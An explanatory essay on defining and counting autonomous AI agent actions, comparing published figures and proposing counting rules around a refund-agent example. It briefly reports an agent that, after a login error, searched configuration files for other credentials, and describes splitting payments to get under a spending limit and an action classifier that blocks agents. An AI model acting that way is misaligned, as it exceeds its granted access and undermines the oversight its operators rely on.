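# Defining an autonomous AI action for measurement

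## What it means to count autonomous actions

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code, sending messages or moving money. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined its own traffic and reported that software engineers were the first to build and use agents at scale. People in customer service, sales and finance have begun to use them too. Companies and researchers now publish figures for how much of this work happens without a human. Each figure depends on what its makers count and what they accept as human approval.

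A customer of an online lamp shop writes that a lamp arrived with a cracked base and attaches a photo. The shop's agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the returns policy, refunds $40 to the customer's card, writes a reply and closes the ticket. No employee sees any of it, but a month earlier the manager set a rule that the agent may refund up to $50 without asking. Was the refund autonomous?

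The head of customer service counts the agent's $40 refund as an autonomous action because nobody at the shop looked at the photograph or had a chance to suspect that the customer had cracked the lamp. The finance director disagrees because the company decided last month to pay refunds of this size, and the agent merely carried out that decision, as a cashier would. An auditor first wants to know whether the money left at once or sat in a queue until evening, where a clerk could have stopped it.

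All three have the facts right. They disagree about what "autonomous" should mean, mainly because the manager's rule can be seen as either approval or delegation. The rule also covers less than the finance director suggests, since it set the amount but left the agent to decide whether this customer deserved the money. If the manager had written "refund every parcel that the carrier reports lost", the agent would have had almost nothing left to judge, and the finance director would have a better case.

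### The units and the approvals

The word "agent" has no standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents*, and the leading companies stress different properties. The paper quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic about language models that direct their own processes and tool use. Both definitions include some independence. This is awkward for anyone measuring independence, because a system that stops for human approval at every step might not qualify as an agent, and leaving such systems out raises the measured share of autonomous work. For its study of usage, Anthropic chose a simpler definition, an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions. This definition doesn't specify how closely a human watches the system, so that can be measured separately.

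An *action* is one operation that an agent carries out through a tool. In most logs it appears as one tool call, which Lassiter and Bent describe as a response by the agent that triggers a tool to run. A *task* is a piece of work that someone gives an agent with one goal, such as settling the complaint about the lamp, and it usually takes many actions. A *workflow* is a recurring process in which an agent does many tasks of one kind, such as handling the shop's refunds. The complaint about the cracked lamp therefore counts as six actions (only one of which moved money), as one task, or as a small part of one workflow.

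Human approval comes in four forms, which differ in how much of the individual case the human has in view.

| Form of approval | What the human does | In the lamp shop |
|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | Says yes or no to one action before it runs | A clerk clicks "approve" before the $40 leaves |
| Per-task sign-off | Approves a whole task once, either its plan beforehand or its result before it takes effect | A clerk reads the agent's proposed settlement, refund and reply together, and releases it |
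| Batch approval | Approves many separate cases with one decision | At five o'clock a clerk releases the day's 60 refunds at once |
| Standing authorization | Sets a rule in advance that permits a class of future actions | The manager allows refunds up to $50 |

Some companies use *automated review*, in which a second model, rather than a person, decides whether an action may run. The log may well show the action as "approved" even though no human approved it.

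Anyone who produces a figure has to state an *approval rule*, which lists the forms of approval that stop an action from counting as autonomous. The *autonomous share* is then the fraction of the chosen units that count as autonomous under that rule. The choice of rule can change the share greatly. If standing authorization counts as approval, the lamp refund is not autonomous, and neither is any other refund within the limit. An agent that always stays within its permissions would then have an autonomous share close to zero whatever it did, because someone wrote those permissions. If the rule instead requires that a human looked at the case, every refund under $50 that the agent pays out alone is autonomous.

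### Authority held, authority used and effective control

An agent's "authority" can refer to any of three quantities. *Authority held* is what the agent is permitted to do alone, such as issuing refunds up to $50, and a measurer can read it from the settings. *Authority used* is what the agent does alone, and measuring it requires a log. *Effective control* is whether a human could have changed the outcome and would have done so, which a measurer can't determine from the settings or an ordinary log.

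The three can change separately, even within one shop. Suppose an agent can issue refunds of up to $50 alone. In March, customers request 400 refunds. The agent issues the 380 that are within the limit, and a clerk approves the other 20 one by one. In April, the manager raises the limit to $500, so authority held grows tenfold, measured in dollars per refund. But lamp prices stay the same, and when customers again request 400 refunds, only two exceed the new limit. The agent now issues 398 refunds alone, up from 380, so its share rises from 95% to 99.5%.

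Suppose also that the shop changes its bank connection in the same month. Until then, all payments went out in one evening run, and the clerk read the list beforehand and occasionally removed one. From April, each payment leaves within seconds. The new connection doesn't change any permissions or increase the number of refunds the agent issues alone, but it removes the last chance for a person to intervene in the 380 small refunds. Losing the evening list may matter more than the tenfold rise that would lead a report on authority held or the 4.5 points that would lead a report on authority used, yet neither report would show it.

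The clerk's 20 approvals in March deserve a second look too. If the clerk had no access to the photographs and said yes to everything, the agent held no authority over large refunds and used none, while the human controlled very little. (Economists draw a similar line between formal and real authority.)

In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, its programming agent, two measures of human control moved in opposite directions. Claude Code asks its user to approve each action by default, but users can switch this off. More experienced users switched it off more often, and they also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. Human control therefore fell with experience when measured by approvals but rose when measured by interruptions. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to watching and stepping in, and argues that effective oversight means "being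 in a position to intervene when it matters".

That is a reasonable account of programmers at their screens, though it covers the "could" in effective control better than the "would". The interruptions are some evidence for the "would", but weaker evidence than their number suggests, because people also stopped Claude when it was slow or when they had enough help to continue alone. The argument does not apply well to the lamp shop at three in the morning, when nobody is in a position to intervene.

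### Why a system's level is not a count

Engineers graded automated systems by how much they left to a person long before language models existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examines the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators, including how the human operator's role changes with the degree of automation. Sheridan's work led to scales of automation levels that came to be used well beyond undersea systems.

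A single grade per system soon proved too coarse. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each function ranges from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can be at a different level for each. For example, the refund agent's autonomy varies by function when a customer wants $80 back and the limit is $50. The agent fetches the order and assesses the photograph without help, but it can only recommend the refund, and it pays only after the clerk clicks to approve it.

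In 2012, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense on science, went further. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, recommended that the department abandon levels of autonomy altogether. The task force argued that Sheridan's levels described the state of interaction between human and machine at a given moment of a mission, and that later users had misread them as grades for whole vehicles. A mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and a human may control one while the computer controls another, so a system can be at several levels at once. The task force was worried about the design and purchase of drones, and much of its complaint concerned money wasted on roadmaps, but the point about simultaneous levels applies to any agent that does more than one thing.

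Levels have come back with AI agents all the same, in a more careful form. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They keep it apart from capability, since a very able agent may have to consult its user before every action. They also keep it apart from agency, which in practice depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only call a calculator, but runs all day in the background with no one watching, has low agency and high autonomy. (It would also generate a huge number of autonomous actions, nearly all of them trivial, which is a warning about raw counts.)

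Each of their five levels gives the user a different role. To show that the level is a design decision, they keep the model, the tools and the request the same at every level. In their example, the user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

1. As an *operator*, the user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked.
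2. As a *collaborator*, the user edits a shared plan, hands over the reading, keeps the data analysis, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. A *consultant* can no longer take over. The agent plans and carries out the work and turns to the user for direction and preferences; the user can comment, pause it and ask for changes.
4. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, for instance at a login screen, or when it needs a yes to a consequential action. The user can list such actions in advance.
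5. An *observer* can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

The refund agent with its $50 limit fits the approver level. Suppose two other shops use the same agent with the same limit, and each handles 1,000 refunds in a month. At the shop that sells phone cases, 990 refunds fall under the limit, while at the shop that sells sofas, 40 do. If only a human's yes to the individual refund counts as approval, the autonomous share is 99% at the phone case shop and 4% at the sofa shop. The agent has the same level and authority in both shops. The shares differ because the shops handle different refunds, and the level contains no information about those.

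The uses that Feng and colleagues propose for their levels have the same limit. They suggest that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the maximum level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. A certificate would describe the authority an agent holds, not how much of it the agent uses. Their proposed test runs an agent on benchmark tasks with no help, then adds user involvement round by round until the agent passes a set threshold. This finds the least involvement the agent needs, but it does not measure how much involvement busy people give it in an ordinary week.

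Neighbouring levels can also be nearly the same in practice, as Feng and colleagues observe. If an agent at the approver level can earn money after one click from its user, its risks are close to those of an agent that needs no click. They list "rubber stamping" by inattentive users among the open problems of the approver level. At the observer level, the off-switch would stop the lamp shop's next refund but would not recover the $40 already paid out.

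Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the request, human or AI, so their framework could mislead anyone who uses it to measure human involvement. An agent that checks every step with another agent would rank low on their scale, even though no person took part in the work. The definition makes sense for engineers who build systems out of many agents, but anyone measuring human approval would have to go through the levels again and check whether the user was a human or an AI.

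### Who wants the figure

People with very different expectations are interested in the figure. In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly and stay under the control of people and organisations, with that control becoming a growing part of human work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) fear that humans will lose influence gradually, without a sudden takeover. They argue that competition will press firms to delegate authority to AI systems, and that firms which insist on strict human oversight will fall behind. When they wrote, they thought the process had barely begun, because individual humans still guided most economic activity, though algorithms already made some choices in product recommendation, trading and logistics. They call for attempts to estimate the degree of disempowerment. A rising count of refunds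 that no human looked at would fit either forecast. The forecasts differ on whether someone at the shop could still stop a bad refund, and would.

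## What the published figures count

Some of the main published figures count tool calls, and others count companies that have loosened their rules or people who have let an AI shop for them. All of these are easier to measure than whether a person could still have stopped the refund.

### Anthropic's million tool calls

Anthropic's February 2026 study gives the most direct count of agents' actions. Anthropic's customers build their own agents on its API, which lets other companies' software use Claude, and Anthropic cannot reliably link their separate requests into sessions. It therefore randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls and had Claude judge each one from the customer's standing instructions and the conversation up to that point. Claude judged that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one kind of safeguard, 73% had a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible.

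The 80% is weaker evidence of human involvement than it seems, because a safeguard can be a restricted permission as well as a human approval. The lamp shop agent's $50 limit, for example, is a safeguard even when everyone who works there is asleep. So the 80% partly describes the authority agents hold, while the 73% is closer to describing the authority they use. Subtracting the 73% from 100% leaves an autonomous share of 27%.

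The 0.8% comes to about 8,000 calls. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, so at least one of the six actions in the lamp complaint is irreversible. The share in the sample is much lower, probably because so many of the calls programming agents make are to read and edit files.

The approval rule behind the 73% is loose, because "in some way" can cover both a clerk who approves every refund and a programmer who guides the work through conversation without approving any single step. A reader who counts only per-action approval can't work out from the 73% what share of actions had it.

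Researchers who checked Claude's labels by hand found that it was nearly always right when it labelled a call as having no human involved, but that it sometimes found a human where there was none. Anthropic therefore calls its estimates of human involvement an upper bound. The mistake is easy to make because many transcripts contain the words of someone who isn't steering the agent. The lamp customer, for example, wrote a complaint, but no human supervised what followed. If one in ten of the calls that Claude labelled as involving a human had no such involvement, the share with human involvement would fall from 73% to about 66%, and the autonomous share would rise from 27% to about 34%.

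(Anthropic isn't quite consistent here. One footnote has Claude "sometimes" seeing humans who weren't there. Another has it overestimating human involvement "often", and gives 80%, the safeguards figure, as the upper bound on direct human oversight. The 73% is the tighter limit.)

Even so, the 73% is a ceiling only on the human involvement visible in the transcripts, not on human involvement as a whole. A customer may review an agent's work after it has left the API, where Anthropic cannot see it. When the lamp shop still paid its refunds in one evening run, a clerk read the list first, but the agent's conversation had no record of this, so Claude would have marked those refunds as having no human involved. This error makes human involvement look too low, while Claude's misreadings make it look too high, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

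Sampling tool calls at random also over-represents tasks that take many calls, as Anthropic acknowledges. A programming agent that edits forty files has forty chances to enter the sample, while an agent that books a restaurant table in two calls has two. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

This skew affects the result because human involvement varies with the kind of task. Humans had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security holes. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. It couldn't test the second explanation on API traffic because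 it doesn't know how experienced those users are. Whatever the cause, if customers moved on to harder work, the overall share of calls with human involvement could fall even if no one changed an agent's permissions.

Some of the calls may have had no effect in the world. Anthropic couldn't separate live use from tests or tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered went through, and it suspects that many of the riskiest-looking calls were security evaluations. It also had Claude score calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, and averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Automatic cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 and 4.4. These scores rank groups of actions against each other, so a measurer can't convert them into the share of actions that were autonomous.

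Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product, so it used other units there. One is the turn, which runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The 45 minutes is therefore the length of a very rare turn, not the usual time that Claude works alone.

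The two measures of control that moved in opposite directions, approvals and interruptions, also have different denominators. New users switched on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of *sessions*, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% to around 9% of *turns*. A session can contain many turns, so comparing the 20-point rise with the 4-point rise can't show whether control fell on balance. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session, which is not a share, fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people also uses sessions, so its results aren't directly comparable with the API figures either.

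### Surveys of companies

In a survey, one person usually answers for a whole company. A company that lets an agent do one thing on its own gives the same "yes" as one that lets it do almost everything.

In October, Zorz (2026) reported on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*. According to the article's short description, 70% of organizations let agents act "without human sign-off". The article itself reports the narrower finding that 70% of respondents said AI at their organization now decides or does things that a person would have had to approve a year earlier.

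Because of the comparison with last year, this question measures change. The lamp shop's manager could truthfully say yes if she raised the refund limit from $50 to $60, while a firm whose software has placed orders without approval for ten years under unchanged rules could truthfully say no. The 70% is therefore the share of companies that have recently extended their AI's authority. It doesn't measure how far they extended it or how often the AI uses it.

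Illumio published the survey (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). The company sells security software that restricts what systems can reach, and its vice president recommends strict limits on what agents can reach. Illumio therefore has a commercial interest in finding that authority is outpacing control, though the finding may still be true.

Far fewer respondents agreed when the same survey asked more specific questions. 32% were comfortable letting AI run security investigations without human review, 29% letting it deploy code changes unsupervised, and 26% letting it grant or revoke access. Just 49% said they could fully see and audit every action an agent takes, so the rest would struggle to produce a figure for authority used.

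*The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, from the security vendor Darktrace, also has a 70% figure, but it means almost the opposite of Illumio's. The report draws on an online survey of 1,540 security leaders and practitioners in 14 countries, conducted in October and November 2025. Of those surveyed, 70% said the AI in their security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks, could act *with* human approval, and only 14% said it could act independently. Darktrace asked about the current level of autonomy in one department, while Illumio asked about change across the company. Among executives, 18% believed their AI could act independently, which Darktrace reads as a sign that leaders have lost touch with daily practice.

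VentureBeat, a technology news site, sponsors and publishes its own survey. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a fall from 75% in July to 56% in August. Production changes are changes to the live systems that a company and its customers depend on. Both figures include companies that don't yet let AI agents make such changes but are building systems to permit them within a year.

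The August survey had 140 respondents. Of these, 27%, or about 38 people, said their organizations already let some low-risk agents deploy changes without human validation. Another 20% were working towards it, 35% ruled it out for the foreseeable future, 16% had no autonomous agents, and the rest were unsure. VentureBeat then excluded respondents without agents, which raised the 27% to 32% and the 20% to 24%, and added the two to get 56%. The 56% therefore includes organizations still working towards allowing this, while the 27% and 32% count only those that already do.

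VentureBeat's approval rule is fairly clear. VentureBeat counts a company if it lets certain changes through on the results of automated evaluations alone, which is a form of automated review.

The drop of 19 points in a month is harder to interpret. VentureBeat surveyed a separate, self-selected group of readers and panel members each time, and the August group contained more people with the final say over AI purchases (53%, against 44% in July). Plumb points out that the figure also fell among those buyers, from 88% to 61%. The different mix of job roles is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, but the two surveys reached different buyers, and the more cautious ones may have been more willing to reply in August.

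The wording of the question may matter as much as the month of the survey. In August, *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds* (Millares, 2026) reported that 98% of enterprise leaders would let agents change production systems autonomously if the right safeguards were in place. Caylent, which published the survey, sells cloud services. Almost anyone can agree to that condition, since each respondent can imagine whichever safeguards would satisfy them. By comparison, VentureBeat found that 32% already allow some such changes, and Illumio found that 29% are comfortable with unsupervised code deployment. The samples also differ, so wording doesn't explain the whole gap, but a headline writer could call any of these numbers the share of companies that trust agents in production.

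Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone*, reports that 77% of companies hesitate to let AI act without human approval. This is compatible with Illumio's 70%, because a company can hesitate to let AI act without approval and still allow it.

*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a November survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The survey covered five categories of AI. In each, more than half of the respondents said the systems their teams use can act within defined rules without routine review, or can finish whole processes with no human approval. The shares ranged from 54% for standalone generative tools to 59% for conversational AI and virtual agents.

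That answer combines actions taken "within defined rules" with processes that have no human approval at all, and an approval rule has to separate the two. Acting within defined rules is standing authorization, like the $50 limit. The lamp shop's head of customer service would call such actions autonomous, and the finance director would not. Because the published result counts both categories together, neither manager can get a usable share from it.

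The five categories also include robotic process automation, software that repeats fixed steps such as copying invoice numbers from one system into another. Companies used it long before language models could call tools, and much of it requires no decisions by the software. A manager who answers "yes, it runs without review" may be describing a script. Managers were also reporting on their own teams, so, as Pogorelec notes, the figures reflect what they believe is running. The research firm Vanson Bourne carried out the survey. Pogorelec quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a technology consultancy, on the results but doesn't say who paid for the survey.

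EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* counts people. The accounting and consulting firm surveyed more than 18,000 people in 23 countries, and 16% said they had used AI that acts on their behalf in the past six months. The uses EY lists include banking, automatic purchases and rides in self-driving vehicles. The figure measures use and not just permission, but someone who took one driverless taxi counts as much as someone whose AI does the shopping every week. It shows how widespread use is among the population, and could stay the same even if the number of autonomous actions grew tenfold.

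### OpenAI's success rate, and two forecasts

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) counts tasks. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The hours indicate the size of the task, not how long the agent ran.

The 46% figure is mainly a success rate, and it treats failure differently from the other figures. If an agent works for three hours without a human and produces something useless, all its tool calls are autonomous in a count like Anthropic's, but the task is excluded from the 46%. The remaining 54% can therefore include tasks that an agent failed alone as well as tasks it finished with help, so it isn't the share of tasks with human involvement.

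"Unaided" also covers only part of the job, because people still choose the tasks and hand them over. When OpenAI announced its "automated research intern" in September, it meant a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction. People may also step in after the handover. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stops on its own, 35% of the stops are to offer the user a choice between approaches and 12% are to ask for missing passwords or other access. Anyone counting unaided tasks has to decide whether choosing an approach or supplying a password is aid. If both are, fewer tasks count as unaided.

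The 46% also depends on the mix of tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of these checks. They failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. If researchers gave their agents only these two kinds of work, the overall success rate would be 46% when checks made up 39% of the tasks and 57% when they made up 60%, even if no agent had improved. Researchers who learn what their agents are good at will probably give them more of that work, so some of the rise since March could come from better delegation.

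Forecasts also cannot be checked yet. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) reports that 61% of the business leaders surveyed expect most of the AI agents in use within four years to be "generally autonomous (with humans acting as oversight)". The autonomous share of those agents' actions depends on what "oversight" means. If humans approve each action, the share would be zero under an approval rule that accepts per-action approval, but if they read a monthly report, it could be 100%.

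The market research firm Gartner has forecast that agentic AI will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from 0% in 2024. Unlike Anthropic's 27%, which is a share of what agents do, this is a share of all decisions at work, including those that people make. Testing the forecast would therefore require counting people's decisions too, and its wording leaves open what counts as a decision. A clerk who refunds $40 might have made one decision (to pay) or three (to believe the photograph, to apply the returns policy and to pay). Gartner evidently leaves out older kinds of automated decision, since its figure for 2024 is zero and banks' software was already blocking suspicious card payments without asking anyone. Even with those excluded, two careful people could measure the same office in 2028 and disagree about whether the forecast came true.

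### Reading autonomy from the code

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues propose scoring an agent's orchestration code, the program that connects the model to its tools and determines what happens after each step. This method requires neither logs nor questionnaires. They assess the impact the agent can have and the oversight it is under, and they demonstrated the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and on some applications made with it. In AutoGen, for example, an inspector can check in minutes whether a developer has set an agent to ask a person for input at every turn, only when the exchange is about to end, or never.

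*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* argues in its abstract that inspecting an agent's code avoids the cost and risk of running the agent on test tasks. Code inspection could also fill a gap in Anthropic's data. If a customer's program holds every payment until a clerk releases it, that step may be visible in the code but not in the API traffic.

An inspector can tell from the code what authority the AI holds, and would therefore give the phone case shop and the sofa shop the same score, just as they share a level. The inspector can't tell from the code whether the clerk who releases the payments reads them first.

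Another difficulty is that the same level means quite different things on different scales. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) compares five existing scales in a table. On the scale for cars, level 4 means that the car supplies its own fallback when something goes wrong. On a scale of human oversight, it means that the AI acts and informs a human afterwards. On a scale drawn from the task tests of METR, which evaluates AI models, it means that the AI can do work that takes a day, which is a measure of ability rather than autonomy.

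### How 73% and 70% can both be true

Anthropic's 73% and Illumio's 70% can both be true of the same companies, because Anthropic's figure is the share of tool calls with a human in the loop and Illumio's is the share of organizations that have dropped an approval. In a hypothetical group of ten companies, each company's agents make 1,000 tool calls. Three of the companies keep a human involved in every call. The other seven have stopped requiring approval for some actions that needed it a year ago, and those actions come to 2,700 calls. Then 70% of the companies have dropped an approval, and 73% of the calls still involve a human.

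| | 73% (Anthropic) | 70% (Illumio, as Zorz reports it) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One tool call | One organization, for which one person answers |
| Denominator | 998,481 calls from the API of one AI company | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers |
| What makes a unit count | A human seems to be involved in some way | AI now does something that needed human approval a year ago |
| Who judges | Claude, from the context of the call | The respondent |
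| Quantity | Authority used (the part that agents did *not* use alone) | Recent growth in authority held |
| The remainder | 27% of calls with no visible human | 30% that didn't report such a change, including any that dropped approval earlier |
| Effect of one newly permitted action, used once a year | Almost none | Can turn a "no" into a "yes" |

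## Choosing the unit: action, task or workflow

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collects the logs of programmers who agreed to publish their work with coding agents. It contains almost 18,000 sessions, 229,000 human prompts and 2 million tool calls, or roughly 110 tool calls per session. The share of this work that counts as autonomous depends heavily on whether the denominator is sessions, prompts or tool calls.

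### What each unit can answer

Counting actions suits questions about permissions and harm, because an agent causes harm through particular actions and most permission systems work at that level. Actions are also the easiest unit to count, since a log records each tool call. If the lamp shop wants to know how often it pays out money without a clerk's approval, it should count refunds.

However, the size of an action depends on how an engineer designed the tools. The lamp shop's agent issues a refund in one call, but an agent working through a web browser would have to open the order page, type the amount and click a button. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated websites, with tasks such as posting a comment or upvoting a post. On the site modelled on GitLab, an agent that had to ask before every consequential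 step, such as a click, would have needed about three approvals per task, though the person who wanted a comment posted would think of it as one thing.

Raw counts also give the most weight to whatever an agent repeats most. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, a group of routine checks that systems were still running averaged 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. An agent that makes such a check every minute performs 43,200 autonomous actions in a 30-day month. The lamp shop's 400 refunds would be less than 1% of the combined total.

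A task is closer to what customers and managers have in mind. The customer with the cracked lamp wants to know whether a person considered the complaint, and a manager planning next month's shifts wants to know how many complaints needed a clerk. But a human may take part in some actions of a task and not in others, so the measurer needs a rule for classifying the whole task. The rule could count a task as autonomous when at least one action ran without approval, only when every action did, or when the most important action (here the refund) did.

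Kolluri and colleagues measure autonomy by degree rather than as a yes or no. They plot the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* human interventions, for each value of *k*. At *k* = 0 this counts only tasks completed with no human help, and with no limit on *k* it is an ordinary success rate. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, and assumed that a human would approve whatever a successful agent asked for. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, a basic agent that asked before every consequential action completed 24.3% of the tasks at *k* = 0. The team's own agent, which plans its work to need fewer approvals, completed 59.1%. The other 41% includes failed tasks, as does the remainder for OpenAI's 46%, so it isn't the share that needed a human.

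One of their examples shows how much the count depends on the unit. A user asks an agent to work through a ten-item to-do list that arrived in an email. Because an attacker could have planted instructions in the email, the agent either asks the user to approve each item or asks the user once to vouch for the email. The second method reduces human interventions from ten to one. If only per-action approval counts as human involvement, it also raises the number of autonomous actions from zero to ten. The number of tasks with any human involvement is the same under both methods.

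A workflow count shows how many of an organization's processes would continue without people. The lamp shop might find that three of its twelve workflows would. The count doesn't measure volume, and exceptions make workflows hard to classify. In March, the agent issued 380 of the 400 refunds alone and a clerk approved the other 20, so two managers could reasonably classify the refund workflow differently. It is more useful to state where in the workflow a human steps in and what share of cases reaches that point. Still, some kinds of human involvement can be recorded only at the workflow level. If the manager reads a sample of the agent's replies every Friday, she supervises the workflow without taking part in any particular refund.

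Another possible unit is the decision. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions in which a classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Those two figures are informative, but a combined figure would depend on how finely the classifier divided the work. At these rates, a session with 3 planning and 12 execution decisions has a human share of 30%, and a session with 10 and 5 has a human share of 53%. Logs record each tool call but not each decision, so there is little to check the classifier's list against.

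### Where one action ends

A count of actions needs rules for where one action ends and the next begins, and the measurer should write them down before looking at the results. A useful test is whether a human could sensibly approve or refuse each proposed action separately.

Programmers often join several shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) into one line with the symbol &&, which runs each command only if the one before it succeeded. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier that reviews actions in this mode treats such a chain as one action. This rule also makes sense for counting, because a reviewer has to accept or refuse the whole line. The chain should take the category of its most serious part, so a line that reads nine files and deletes a tenth counts as a deletion. Shell commands make up more than 45% of the tool calls in SWE-chat,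 so the rule can affect a large part of a programming log. Under this rule, an agent that starts writing longer chains will seem to act less often.

The one exception should be a single command that refunds 60 customers. It should count as 60 actions because it settles 60 separate cases, and a clerk could sensibly refuse one refund and allow the rest.

Actions that only read should be counted separately from actions that change something, and the main figure should use only the changes. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents that help scientists run large computations. They can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's own project folders without approval, but must always ask before submitting a computation. Claude Code's auto mode also lets file reads and searches skip review. Because so many systems allow reading by default, including it raises the autonomous share without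 showing much about how people supervise agents. In the lamp complaint, three of the six actions only read something. If a clerk approved only the refund, five of the six actions were autonomous (83%), but only two of the three changes were (67%).

An action should count as a read only if it changes nothing and sends nothing out. Fetching a web page can fail this test because the request can carry private data, and Anthropic's classifier reviews web fetches. Reads still need their own line in the results, because some are breaches in themselves. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use.

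A retry should not count as a separate action when the first attempt had no effect. If an agent sends a $40 refund again because the bank's server failed, the log shows two calls. The measurer should count one action if the customer got one refund, and two if both payments went through.

A refusal should be counted differently from a failure. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent is told why and looks for a safer way to continue. A human is alerted only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The blocked action never ran, so it belongs in a separate count of attempts. Whatever the agent does next is a new action, even if it has the same aim. Suppose a clerk refuses an agent's proposed $40 refund, and the agent then sends the customer a $40 voucher without asking. Recording the voucher as a retry would make it look like part of a refund that a human had considered,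 although it may be the action in that month's log that most needs attention.

Agents also pass work to subagents, which are other agents that they start and instruct. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, the agent did this at least once. The subagent's actions should count towards the original task, and the first agent's instructions should never count as human approval. Those instructions are easy to mistake for approval in a log because, as Anthropic explains, they appear in the subagent's record where a user's message would, which makes the work look fully authorized. Auto mode therefore checks work both when an agent hands it over and when the results come back.

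Counting each hand-off as a new task would also inflate the share of tasks that have an AI as their user. *Codified Context* (2026) reports 283 sessions, 2,801 human prompts and 1,197 agent invocations for a single software project. If each session and each invocation counted as a task, 81% of the 1,480 tasks would have an AI as their user, even though people wrote about ten prompts per session.

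The last boundary is between separate payments and a single purchase. A shop's agent with a $50 limit per order can buy $120 worth of packing material by placing three $40 orders. The log shows three autonomous actions within the agent's authority, but the shop has made one purchase at more than twice the limit. The measurer should combine payments made to the same payee for the same purpose within a fixed period, such as 24 hours, and compare the total with the limit, whether or not the agent was trying to avoid it. Refunds to three different customers still count as three actions because the payees differ.

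### From actions to tasks

Even with perfect boundaries, a share of actions doesn't translate directly into a share of tasks. Suppose a human approves each action with probability *h*, independently of the others, and each task has *n* actions. The share of tasks in which a human approved every action is then *h*ⁿ, and the share in which a human approved none is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. With *h* = 0.7 and *n* = 10, these shares are 2.8% and about six in a million. A company could therefore truthfully report either that 30% of actions are autonomous or that 97.2% of tasks contain an autonomous action.

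The share of tasks with at least one autonomous action also rises with the length of the task. If humans approve 99% of actions, 9.6% of ten-action tasks contain an autonomous action, but 63.4% of hundred-action tasks do. Anthropic found that Claude typically took about five actions after a novice's prompt and about 12 after an expert's. If both users approved 95% of actions, 23% of the novice's prompts and 46% of the expert's would lead to at least one autonomous action, although both users were equally careful.

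But approvals are rarely independent. A user who switches on full automatic approval approves no more actions by hand that session, while a cautious colleague may review and approve each one. The table shows four ways that 30% of actions could be autonomous if every task has ten actions.

| Pattern of approval | Tasks with at least one autonomous action | Tasks with no approval at all |
|---|---|---|
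| Each action has an independent 70% chance of approval | 97.2% | 0.0006% |
| Humans approve everything in 70% of tasks and nothing in the rest | 30% | 30% |
| Humans approve nothing in 20% of tasks, and each action in the others has an 87.5% chance | 79% | 20% |
| The same three kinds of action run without approval in every task | 100% | 0% |

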